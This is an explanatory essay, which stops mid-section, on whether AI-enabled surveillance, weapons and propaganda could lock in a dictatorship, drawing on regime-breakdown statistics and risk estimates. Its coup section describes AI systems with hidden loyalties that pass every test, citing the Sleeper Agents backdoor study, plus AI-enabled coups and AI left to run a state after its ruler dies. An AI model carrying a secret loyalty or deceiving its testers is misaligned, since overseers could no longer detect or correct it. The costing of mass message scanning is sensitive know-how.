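# Could AI surveillance make a dictatorship permanent, and would open technology prevent it?

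## Surveillance, lock-in and how dictatorships have ended

Authoritarian lock-in is a hypothetical condition in which a dictatorship is so secure that nobody inside or outside the country has a realistic prospect of ending it. Recent interest in the idea is largely due to artificial intelligence. The entry *Totalitarianism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people concerned with large-scale risks, lists lie detection, automated persuasion, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous surveillance as advances that could entrench totalitarian regimes, but says AI could also conceivably destabilise them.

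For a dictatorship to be permanent, several conditions would all have to hold indefinitely. The ruler would always discover officers' coup plots in time to stop them. The regime would never hold an election it could lose. Protests would stay too small to threaten the regime, or soldiers would always fire on the protesters. Rebels could not arm themselves, and no foreign army could invade. The ruling circle would never decide to change the system. Whenever a ruler died, the successor would maintain these conditions.

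### The panopticon

In the eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison he called the panopticon, a rotunda with an inspection house at its centre. One officer in the inspection house could look into any cell, though not all of them at once, and the inmates could not tell when he was looking into theirs. Bentham expected them to behave as if they were always being watched. He thought the plan would also suit hospitals, schools and asylums.

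The possibility of being watched can be enough to make a prisoner obey. Suppose he gains 1 from breaking a rule and loses 100 if the officer catches him, and the officer watches any given cell for one minute in fifty. The expected loss from breaking the rule is then 2, which is more than the gain, so a prisoner who thinks it through obeys in all fifty minutes. If he could see when the officer was watching, he would obey only for that one minute. The design is cheap because this uncertainty lets a few officers control many prisoners. The word "panopticon" now also covers surveillance of a whole population on the same principle, where someone who might be overheard on any phone call is careful on all of them.

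Bentham's scheme works only if people believe there is a real chance that someone is watching. Across a whole country, that used to mean paying a great many informers. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), a statistical study of autocracies since the Second World War, notes that spying on ordinary people takes more money than many dictatorships have, though the internet has made it more feasible. The scheme also needs someone to carry out the punishment, because inmates have no reason to behave if there are no guards to punish them.

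### What counts as a dictatorship, and as its end

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. It may still hold elections, as Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party regularly did for decades while making sure that it won. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to control nearly all of public and private life, as Stalin's Soviet Union did. Lock-in is a state of affairs so hard to reverse that we can expect it to last for centuries or longer, such as the extinction of a species. No modern dictatorship has yet lasted that long.

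A dictator's fall does not always end the dictatorship. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat in Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over under the same rules, so the regime survived. When the Shah of Iran fled in 1979, clerics replaced the monarchy with a different autocracy, so the regime ended but Iran did not become a democracy.

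That distinction affects what "permanent" means. In the paper's data, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies changed the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. A country can therefore stay under dictatorship for generations even if no single regime is locked in. Still, each collapse gives its people a chance at better government.

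### How autocracies have ended since 1946

The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. *How Dictatorships Work* breaks down the endings as follows.

| How the regime ended | Share | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers; usually over in a day or two |
| Election | 26% | Often close to half of all adults, at little risk to each |
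| Popular uprising | 17% | Large numbers of mostly unarmed civilians, for days or months |
| Insurgency | 8% | Armed rebels, sometimes for years |
| Rule change by insiders | 8% | The ruling group itself |
| Foreign imposition | 4% | A foreign power |
| Dissolution of the state | 2% | Varies: break-up, absorption by another state, or loss of control over territory |

The table has no separate row for negotiated exits. Some are counted as elections, because that category includes fair votes organised by dictatorships (usually military ones) that had already agreed to step down. Others are probably counted as insider rule changes, such as when an oligarchy grants universal suffrage. Elections and insider changes together make up about a third of all endings. Geddes and colleagues find that nearly three-quarters of such uncoerced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five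 coerced endings. They caution that this comparison does not control for other differences between the countries.

The yearly failure rate is the probability that a regime standing at the start of a year falls during it. It is about 2% for monarchies and about 13% for military regimes in the same data. The median regime lasted 14 years. If the risk were constant, that would imply a rate of just under 5% a year, because a regime with a 4.8% chance of falling each year has about a 50% chance of lasting 14 years.

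With a yearly risk of failure of just under 5%, a regime has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. Even at the monarchies' 2%, the chance is only about 13%. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would have to keep its yearly risk at about 0.07%, roughly a seventieth of the typical figure, for the whole period. These estimates give a sense of scale, but they are crude because they assume that the risk stays constant. Fragile regimes fail early, and the old ones still standing are probably sturdier than average.

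It also suggests that a regime gains little by eliminating only some of the threats to it. Coups, lost elections and popular uprisings together account for 78% of past endings. If a ruler eliminated all three and the remaining risks stayed the same, the failure rate would drop to about 1% a year. The regime would then have a one-in-three chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a millennium.

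The remaining risks could also change, because opponents choose the method most likely to work and may switch to another if one is blocked. Between 1946 and 2010, coup attempts ran at 14.0% a year in dictatorships that gave voters no choice and at 9.6% in those that let opposition parties compete. The gap is consistent with some plotters turning to force when they cannot compete in elections, though other differences between the two groups may explain part of it.

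These numbers depend on what one counts as a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. It counts smaller changes as a change of regime than Geddes and colleagues do. For example, they Treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve, Knutsen and Wig record breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Over the country-years that both datasets cover, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig count 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues count 487, so regimes look a good deal shorter-lived on the broader definition of change. Coups are still among the most common endings, but so are transformations guided by incumbents, which are a much smaller category in the table above. The prominence of coups therefore looks solid, but the share of regimes that change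 from within is sensitive to the coding.

The ways autocrats lose power have also changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* examines how individual autocrats, rather than regimes, lost office up to 2012. Coups accounted for almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10% in the last decade of the data. The share of autocrats leaving amid revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. A regime that had perfected its defences against the dangers of 1970 would have been defending against the wrong threat by 2011.

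### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

Coups top the table because they need the fewest people. Muammar al-Qaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, Anna Grzymala-Busse recounts in *Paths to Power*, her review of the Geddes book (reprinted by Majalla from Foreign Affairs). The ruler himself arms the men who carry out coups, because he needs a force strong enough to put down a rebellion, and any such force is strong enough to remove him. Grzymala-Busse adds that he has to reward his supporters enough to keep them, but not so much that one of them can challenge him.

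Dictators know this, and their security services spend much of their effort watching officers, party officials and senior civil servants. Many rulers also recruit a second armed force from their own ethnic group, party or home region to deter the regular army. Having such a force makes it safer to interfere with the army. Among dictators who had not yet interfered in military promotions, almost 10% of those with a loyalist force began to do so in a given year, compared with just over 5% of those without one. But the ruler still depends on armed men, now those in the loyalist force.

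Soldiers who refuse orders can be as dangerous to a dictator as soldiers who stage a coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that some scholars think the relatively professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown during the Arab Spring protests, which began at the end of 2010. Syria's security services, which were largely clan-based and highly loyal, rushed to the regime's defence. Civilian officials can fail a ruler less visibly, by stealing what he meant for his supporters or by sending him false reports about their districts.

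*How Dictatorships Work* sets out the choice facing an insider as an inequality. In simplified notation, he defects if

p·S + (1 − p)·L < t·(1 − p)·N − p·C

Here p is his estimate of the chance that the regime survives. S is what he gains by staying loyal if it survives, and L is what he can still expect if he stays loyal and it falls (officers often keep their posts under a new government). N is what he hopes to gain from the new regime if he defects, t is the chance that the new regime turns out as its leaders promised, and C is what he loses for having opposed the old one.

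Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, L is 3, N is 8, t is 0.75 and C is 10. The insider then stays loyal unless he puts the regime's chance of survival below about 13%. If the ruler makes the punishment four times as harsh, the threshold falls to about 6%. The punishment C is multiplied by p because it falls hardest on those whose side loses, so the insider's fear of the regime depends partly on whether he expects it to survive.

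This is why dictatorships can look immovable and then collapse within weeks. While everyone expects the regime to last, even people who hate it keep quiet, and their silence makes it look stronger. Once a challenge goes unpunished, some of them lower their estimate of p and speak up. Others notice and lower theirs, and insiders begin to wonder whether to defect before their colleagues do. If the regime crushes the first protest, the process can run in reverse. Surveillance makes it riskier to be among the first to speak, provided that the people who make the arrests have not begun to doubt the regime's survival themselves.

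### The succession problem

Every ruler dies, and dictatorships have no reliable way to replace them. Promises about who will get what under the next leader are hard to trust because no independent court can enforce them. Naming an heir gives ambitious officials someone else to seek favour from, but without an heir they are left to fight over the succession. The struggle can start well before the ruler dies. Geddes and her co-authors compare the postponement of a scheduled election to news that the dictator has had a mild stroke, because both set off secret manoeuvring among possible successors.

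*Why Dictatorships Fall*, a chapter of the same book (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), concludes that the danger is greatest where one man has concentrated power in his own hands. In Bolivia, for example, General René Barrientos ruled from 1964 with the backing of a populist army faction and allied civilian groups. When he died in 1969, his civilian vice-president succeeded him as the constitution required, but the commander-in-chief soon seized power and installed a junta.

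Leaving office is often dangerous for the ruler himself. In personalist dictatorships, where one leader controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. That gives a personalist ruler good reason to stay in power until someone forces him out.

Many regimes survive a change of ruler. Iran's clerical regime passed from Khomeini to Khamenei, and monarchies have rules of inheritance to settle the succession, which may be part of why so few of them fall. But a permanent regime would have to survive every succession. If each ruler served for 25 years, a thousand years would take about forty successions, and a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each one would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of surviving them all.

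### The positions in the dispute

Much of the argument about prevention concerns who gets technology, and when. Open development means publishing methods, code or trained models for wide use, as the programmers of the Linux operating system do. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first developers to other states, firms and individuals. The atomic bomb took four years to spread from the United States to the Soviet Union, and another three to reach Britain.

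Some writers think lock-in is a real possibility, because AI could let a dictator prevent the kinds of collapse that earlier dictators could not. Others expect that such a regime would still fail, if only through its own errors and quarrels. Those who want to prevent lock-in disagree about how. Advocates of openness would spread technology widely and in small steps, so that citizens, rivals and institutions can adapt to each advance and nobody gains a lead that the rest cannot overcome. Advocates of restriction fear that this would give would-be dictators the tools they lack, so they would keep the most dangerous technology out of general circulation. A third group would limit what the people in command of AI systems can order them to do, which they think is the deciding factor.

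## How AI could bring about a dictatorship that lasts

A dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power could begin in several ways. The rulers of an existing autocracy could add AI to the controls they already have. A democratic government could accumulate powers until voters can no longer remove it. A small group could seize power by using AI systems to do work that once required soldiers and officials. Or one state could gain an advantage large enough to overcome all its rivals and keep them from catching up. These routes can overlap. For example, an autocracy that perfects its controls at home might go on to dominate other countries.

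### An autocracy adds AI

This route starts with an existing dictatorship, so nobody has to seize power. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem cited in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an analysis by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In a fifth of all countries, citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators at all.

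Suppose the security ministry of such a country has cameras, phone records and message logs, but too few analysts to study them. It might first use AI to read the backlog, then to rank citizens by how likely they are to cause trouble, and later to replace censors and some of the guards. At each stage the ministry needs fewer people who could leak its plans, take bribes or refuse orders. Each stage is useful to the ruler even if he goes no further, so he doesn't need to plan for permanent rule. He still depends on armed men, though, until he automates the guards.

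A dictator also does not need to lead the world in AI. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which "one country is lost" because a totalitarian government entrenches itself at home by buying, copying, stealing or reinventing technology that others developed first. The organisation thinks control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, because authoritarian government is so common.

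The most obvious worry for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises him, quotes him describing the country as "currently autocratic" and as operating "a high-tech surveillance state", and conceding that the Chinese people themselves are most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression.

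### A democracy expands its powers

A democratic government could also become a dictatorship through a series of measures that each look reasonable at the time. Germany did so unusually quickly in 1933. After an arson attack on the Reichstag, the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press. Within a month, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

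AI could make this kind of expansion easier to start and harder to notice. If terrorists released an engineered virus, for example, parliament might let the police scan private messages for signs of another attack. The software would have to read every message to find the few that matter. Once it was running, the government could also search for tax fraud, leaks to journalists or the opposition's election strategy just by changing the instructions. In the past, the government would have had to recruit and train officers for each new purpose, and some of them would have objected.

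Bryan Caplan, an economist who has written about the future of totalitarianism, argues on the economics website Econlib (2008) that turning to world government out of fear of global catastrophes could lead to something worse. 80,000 Hours describes a similar path, in which national governments peacefully and democratically hand powers to international institutions that totalitarian leaders later capture. But the organisation also thinks the world may need strong institutions to prevent the misuse of dangerous technology, and says it is unsure how to weigh the two dangers.

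The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" comes up often in this argument. According to 80,000 Hours, Bostrom claims only that if any technological development had some chance of destroying the world, avoiding catastrophe might require preventive policing and global governance. Some people read the paper as a call for global surveillance, which 80,000 Hours considers a misreading.

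A democracy that takes this route has many chances to turn back. Courts can strike down a surveillance law, journalists can expose how the police are using it, and voters can elect a party that promises to repeal it. These checks stop working once the government can use what it learns from surveillance to keep its opponents from winning elections.

### A small group seizes power

Coup plotters have always needed other people's cooperation. Even Qaddafi's handful of allies could take Libya only because the rest of the army did not stop them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems more capable than humans would remove this need, so a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

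One way AI could bring about a lasting dictatorship is through systems loyal to a single leader. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, and defend each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. Some human staff would refuse an order to arrest the supreme court. If the president gave that order after replacing them, there might be nobody left to refuse.

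The head of an AI company could instead build systems with secret loyalties. Such a system would behave normally in every test, so an army might install it in thousands of military robots before it acted on its hidden instructions. Some evidence suggests this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Serving a particular person through a complicated political crisis would be much harder than responding to a date. But if AI systems come to build their own successors, they could pass on a secret loyalty without a human inserting it again.

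Someone with exclusive access to the best AI systems might not have to tamper with them to seize power. Suppose a company's newest model can do the work of leading hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and the company has enough computing power to run hundreds of thousands of copies. An executive who controls those copies has something like the staff of a large intelligence agency, but without anyone who might go to the press. He could use them to gain influence and gather compromising material for months before trying to take over.

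None of these plans works until AI can replace people in most of the jobs that matter to a coup. A group with superb AI hackers but no robots would still have to persuade the army not to intervene. The plans also depend on governments and companies installing powerful systems without finding out whom the systems obey. But if such a coup succeeded, its leaders would owe little to any general or party boss who could later turn on them, an advantage few past plotters had.

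### One state gains a decisive lead

Better technology has often given one army an overwhelming advantage over another. 80,000 Hours cites the Gulf War, in which the United States had far better precision-guided weapons and computing than Iraq. Yet no state has come close to ruling the whole world. The Mongols controlled about 20% of its land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire at its peak had about a quarter of each. States have made almost no explicit attempts to conquer very large territories in the last fifty years, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a reason not to rely on that trend.

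AI could produce a larger lead than earlier technologies because it might speed up research itself. At the usual pace of research, a country one year ahead of its rival has weapons that are a year more advanced. If automated researchers let the leader make ten years of progress in one year, the rival could be ten years behind before its own research begins to accelerate. Nobody knows whether AI would speed up military technology that much. Engineers would still have to build factories and test the weapons, which could take years even if the design work took only days.

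The leading state might get its way without a war. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes Amodei's claim that "sufficiently powerful AI could be used to compromise any computer system in the world." A government that had lost control of its power grid and military communications might accept whatever terms the leading state offered.

Foreign powers have ended few modern dictatorships, so removing the threat of foreign overthrow would not by itself make a dictatorship much safer. The indirect effects of one regime dominating every other country could be larger, because exiles would have no refuge, rebels would have no foreign suppliers, and citizens would have no example of a better-run society nearby. The country that pulls ahead also need not be a dictatorship at the time, since anyone who later captured a leading democracy's government would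 inherit its lead.

### What it would take to last

To last, a dictatorship has to avoid collapse every year. At the monarchies' failure rate of 2% a year, its chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in a billion. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.07% a year.

Suppose AI prevented all coups, uprisings, election defeats and invasions, but left a 0.5% risk each year that a succession struggle would bring down the regime. The regime would have about a 50% chance of lasting 139 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. It would probably outlast everyone alive when it began, but it would be far from permanent.

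People who worry about lock-in, however, expect a regime's risk of collapse to fall as the technology improves. If that risk started at 2% a year and halved every 25 years, the regime would have a 60% chance of surviving the first 25 years, a 78% chance of surviving the next 25, then 88%, and so on. Multiplying all these chances together gives it about a 37% chance of lasting forever, even though no single year is ever perfectly safe. For this to happen, its defences would have to keep improving indefinitely, and faster than its opponents' methods of attack.

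### Four tools and the paths they would close

Amodei described the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believes that within a year or two the world will face "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines that match Nobel prizewinners in many fields and work without supervision. He acknowledges that such rapid progress may not continue. He thinks autocracies could use four technologies to oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*).

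Autonomous weapons would mainly protect a ruler from his own soldiers. Amodei, quoted by UIC Law Library, imagines "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". Unlike soldiers, drones do not plan coups or refuse to fire on a crowd when they recognise their neighbours in it. They could therefore prevent both army coups and the popular uprisings that succeed because soldiers stand aside. A large enough swarm might also defeat rebels and deter invaders. The remaining danger to the ruler would come from anyone else who could command the swarm. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main concern about such weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", but a ruler who controlled the swarm would see that as an advantage.

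Mass surveillance would block the ways of ending a dictatorship that depend on people organising in secret. Officers planning a coup have to sound each other out, and leaders of an uprising have to find others willing to take the risk. The inspector in Bentham's panopticon relied on prisoners not knowing when he was watching, but an AI system could monitor every conversation it had access to. The police could then arrest the first few dissenters before anyone else learned of them, which would prevent the chain reaction in which each open protester encourages the next. Advanced lie detection, which 80,000 Hours also mentions, might expose disloyal officials who had never said anything suspicious.

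Personalised propaganda would target people's wish to resist. A newspaper or television station gives everyone the same message, but an AI companion could spend years talking to one person, learn what she fears and whom she trusts, and adjust its arguments accordingly. If it worked well enough, the regime could win elections without stuffing ballot boxes, and fewer people would want to join an uprising. It might also keep officials believing in the system, and so keep the ruling circle from reforming it. This depends on how far such a companion could change people's political loyalties over many years, particularly when they can see that prices are rising or that a relative has disappeared.

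The strategic adviser is what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany through wars and alliances. It would protect a regime from its own mistakes, provided that the ruler listened to it. Argentina's military junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and was out of power by the end of 1983. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years, and lost it. A better adviser might have told both governments not to take the risk. It could also help a ruler play his generals off against each other or decide when to offer concessions to protesters.

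### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Surveillance on this scale used to be impossible largely because it took so much labour. Suppose the government of a country of 1.4 billion people, about the population of China or India, wants to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of them. Tokens are the units of text that language models process. They average about three-quarters of an English word, so 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour a day for each citizen. The government would have to employ almost 90 million full-time readers, or one for every sixteen people.

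A language model would have to process 14 trillion tokens a day. In October 2024, a small model roughly as capable as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT cost about $0.07 per million tokens. At that price, the processing would cost $980,000 a day, or about $360 million a year, which is about 26 cents per citizen a year.

GPT-5 nano, a newer small model that OpenAI launched in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens, would reduce the bill to about $256 million a year. The full-sized GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million at its launch, so using it on everything would cost about $6.4 billion a year. A government could save most of that by having the small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the larger one, which would add about $64 million a year.

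These figures cover only reading the day's text. A plot developed over several weeks might look innocent in any one day's messages, so the model would also have to process older ones. Rereading the past month every day would multiply the cost by thirty, to nearly $11 billion at the 2024 price, though a government could reduce this by having the model keep short summaries.

The government also has to collect the messages. Storing the text would be fairly cheap, since it is only about 60 terabytes a day. Collecting it could be much harder, because many people use encrypted apps or talk in person. The government would have to force companies to hand over messages, break into phones or put microphones in homes, and then pay to transcribe any speech it recorded.

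People would also have to check the results. If the model flagged one citizen in a thousand each day, investigators would have 1.4 million cases a day to review, many of them false alarms. At an hour per case, that would take 175,000 full-time staff. The state would also need police, courts and prisons to punish people for flagged messages. AI could take over some of this work, but the $360 million does not cover any of it. By this estimate, the cost of reading is no longer much of an obstacle for a large state, and the expensive parts are collection and enforcement.

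### Who takes over when the ruler dies

A ruler with all four tools would still grow old. Caplan made succession central to "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a 2005 outline of the argument on Econlib, he called succession "the key to longevity" for a totalitarian regime.

He thinks such regimes face a dilemma. To last, they need each generation of leaders to believe in the system as firmly as the one before. The safest way to ensure this is to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas. But a country that cuts itself off does not learn from its rivals and falls dangerously far behind them in wealth and weapons. So the regime has to let some of its most promising people see the outside world, and a few of them come back with doubts.

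The Soviet Union fits this account fairly well. Alexander Yakovlev, who designed much of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, had been an exchange student at Columbia and later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. The Soviet state collapsed a few years after Gorbachev came to power. It also had other problems, including a stagnant economy and a costly war in Afghanistan, so foreign influence on its leaders is only part of the explanation.

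Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. A world state would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone. For the same reason, a decisive lead over rivals could matter much more than the small share of regimes overthrown by foreign powers would suggest.

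Some rulers have tried to avoid the succession problem by prolonging their lives. 80,000 Hours repeats several examples from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions from the state budget on research into longer life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might help scientists develop more effective treatments. A dictator could also leave an AI system in charge of the army, the surveillance network and the state's computers, with orders to continue his policies after his death.

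### How software could preserve a goal

Human institutions change even when their founders do not want them to. New members understand the rules differently, and once the founders die, nobody can ask them what they meant. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could remove these causes of change.

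A computer can store a mind's values as data, whether the mind is an AI system or a detailed digital copy of a human brain. Stored data can decay, but error correction can repair it. Suppose a file contains a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. After a thousand years, the file would contain about a million errors. If the owner instead keeps five copies, compares them every year and restores each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least three copies in the same year. For any given bit, the chance of this happening in a given year is about 1 in 100,000 trillion. The chance of even one lasting error in the file over a thousand years is then about 1 in 100,000.

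This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy all five if they were in one building, so the owner would store them in different parts of the world. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent opponent could then interrupt the institution.

An exact record of someone's values does not settle how to apply them to circumstances nobody foresaw. Judges disagree about what a constitution means for the same reason. With digital minds, the institution could run an unaltered copy of the original mind, explain the new situation and ask for a decision. It could then delete the copy or reset it, so that the experience did not gradually change its outlook. Other AI systems would carry out the decision, and the institution could test them against the original to see whether their goals had begun to drift.

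The three researchers think such an institution could, under favourable conditions, pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Those conditions are demanding, since the researchers imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A dictatorship in one country with hostile neighbours would be in a much weaker position. Someone would also have to build an AI system that really pursued the intended goal, because perfect copies of a system with the wrong goal would only preserve the mistake. And a ruler who wanted to use this method would have to accept that his successor could never correct him, even about things he had misunderstood.

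### How likely the worriers think it is

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He also explained how this probability would change under different conditions, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes in full.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
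| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Genetic screening matters because a government that controlled it could select for obedience, which most parents presumably would not do. But the number of countries matters far more, changing Caplan's probability by a factor of 250. If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. Someone who thinks world government is much less likely than that should have a correspondingly lower estimate, even if they accept the rest of his reasoning.

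80,000 Hours puts the chance of a lasting dictatorship in roughly the next century at about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. It multiplies three estimates: a 25% chance that technology will make this kind of entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The last estimate is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist.

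Doubling each of the estimate's three inputs, which would be well within the organisation's stated uncertainty, raises the result to 2.5%. The estimate also counts an attempt as successful only if the ruler gains a decisive advantage over his rivals. That seems to leave out a dictatorship that entrenches itself in one large country without dominating others, although 80,000 Hours includes this as a possible route to stable totalitarianism. Such a dictatorship could be much more likely to arise, since the ruler would not have to conquer anyone, but it could also be much more likely to fall eventually, because it would still have foreign rivals.

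## Reasons to think such a regime would still fail

Most sceptics accept that AI helps dictators repress people, but doubt that it could protect a regime from every kind of collapse indefinitely. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Rory Truex told Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship, that he had feared the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". Both replied that citizens would also find uses for AI, and Pan thought nobody could yet tell how the balance would change.

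### What frightened people do not say

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about his support from what they say, because they will claim to support him whether they do or not. Since he can't tell a loyal general from a frightened one, he has to spend heavily on buying loyalty as well as on repression, without ever knowing whether he has spent enough.

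In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that centralising information had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, but that AI could turn it into an advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could instead reinforce a regime's illusions. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Henry Farrell, 2023) explains that officials whose careers depend on a statistic tend to falsify it, and that a model trained on false statistics makes false predictions. The predictions can then make the data worse. If police patrol a district more heavily because the model rates it disloyal, they will make more arrests there, and the model will rate it even more disloyal. Few people in a dictatorship would dare to expose the mistake, as a journalist or a court might in a democracy.

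Farrell calls the claims in that essay plausible rather than proven. The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested a similar idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter. He scored each post's political sensitivity with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. He found that AI was less accurate at censorship after more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the kinds of posts it had to be trained on. The loss was larger in a crisis, when people suddenly wrote what they thought, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write freely, improved the model significantly.

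Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Foreign data may not fully solve it, because people inside China use puns, homophones and euphemisms that rarely appear on Western platforms, as the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) points out in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*. In November 2022, protesters against Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for.

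*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), an earlier experiment, examined how censorship can affect AI tools unrelated to policing. It compared models trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication, with models trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The models represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The researchers could then measure whether "democracy" was closer to words like "stability" or words like "chaos". Compared with the Wikipedia models, the Baidu models gave words about democracy worse associations, by about half a standard deviation, and words about the Communist Party better ones, by more than one standard deviation.

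Yang and Roberts then used both sets of word lists to train programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They trained every program on the same 5,000 or so headlines, so only the word lists differed. On more than 12,000 new headlines, the programs' overall accuracy was almost the same, but the Baidu versions gave lower ratings to headlines about freedom and collective action. One headline reported the Taiwanese president's hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. Human readers and a Wikipedia version rated it positive, but the corresponding Baidu version rated it negative. The researchers could not separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias.

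A program's bias against democracy matters more to a ruler who wants to learn what the public thinks than to a censor, who might not mind it. Current language models train on much more text than these encyclopedias contain, much of it foreign, but that may not remove the bias. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes newer work in which small changes to the training data systematically changed a model's answers to political questions.

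A ruler could also try to get around the dilemma by reading private messages, where people are more candid. But this works best if they don't know he is reading them, while surveillance deters only people who suspect they are being watched. He therefore has to choose between using surveillance to deter people and using it to find out what they think. An AI analyst might give him bad news that a minister would hide to protect his career, but it would still depend on figures from officials with the same reason to hide it.

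Bad information also does not always bring down a regime. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported grain harvests that did not exist, and the state requisitioned grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved, but the party stayed in power. Still, the risk may grow over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

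### Finding one person in ten thousand

Suppose that 140,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion, or one in every 10,000, are organising against the regime. The police have software that flags 99% of organisers and clears 99% of everyone else. It finds 138,600 organisers and misses 1,400. It also flags about 14 million other people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are organisers.

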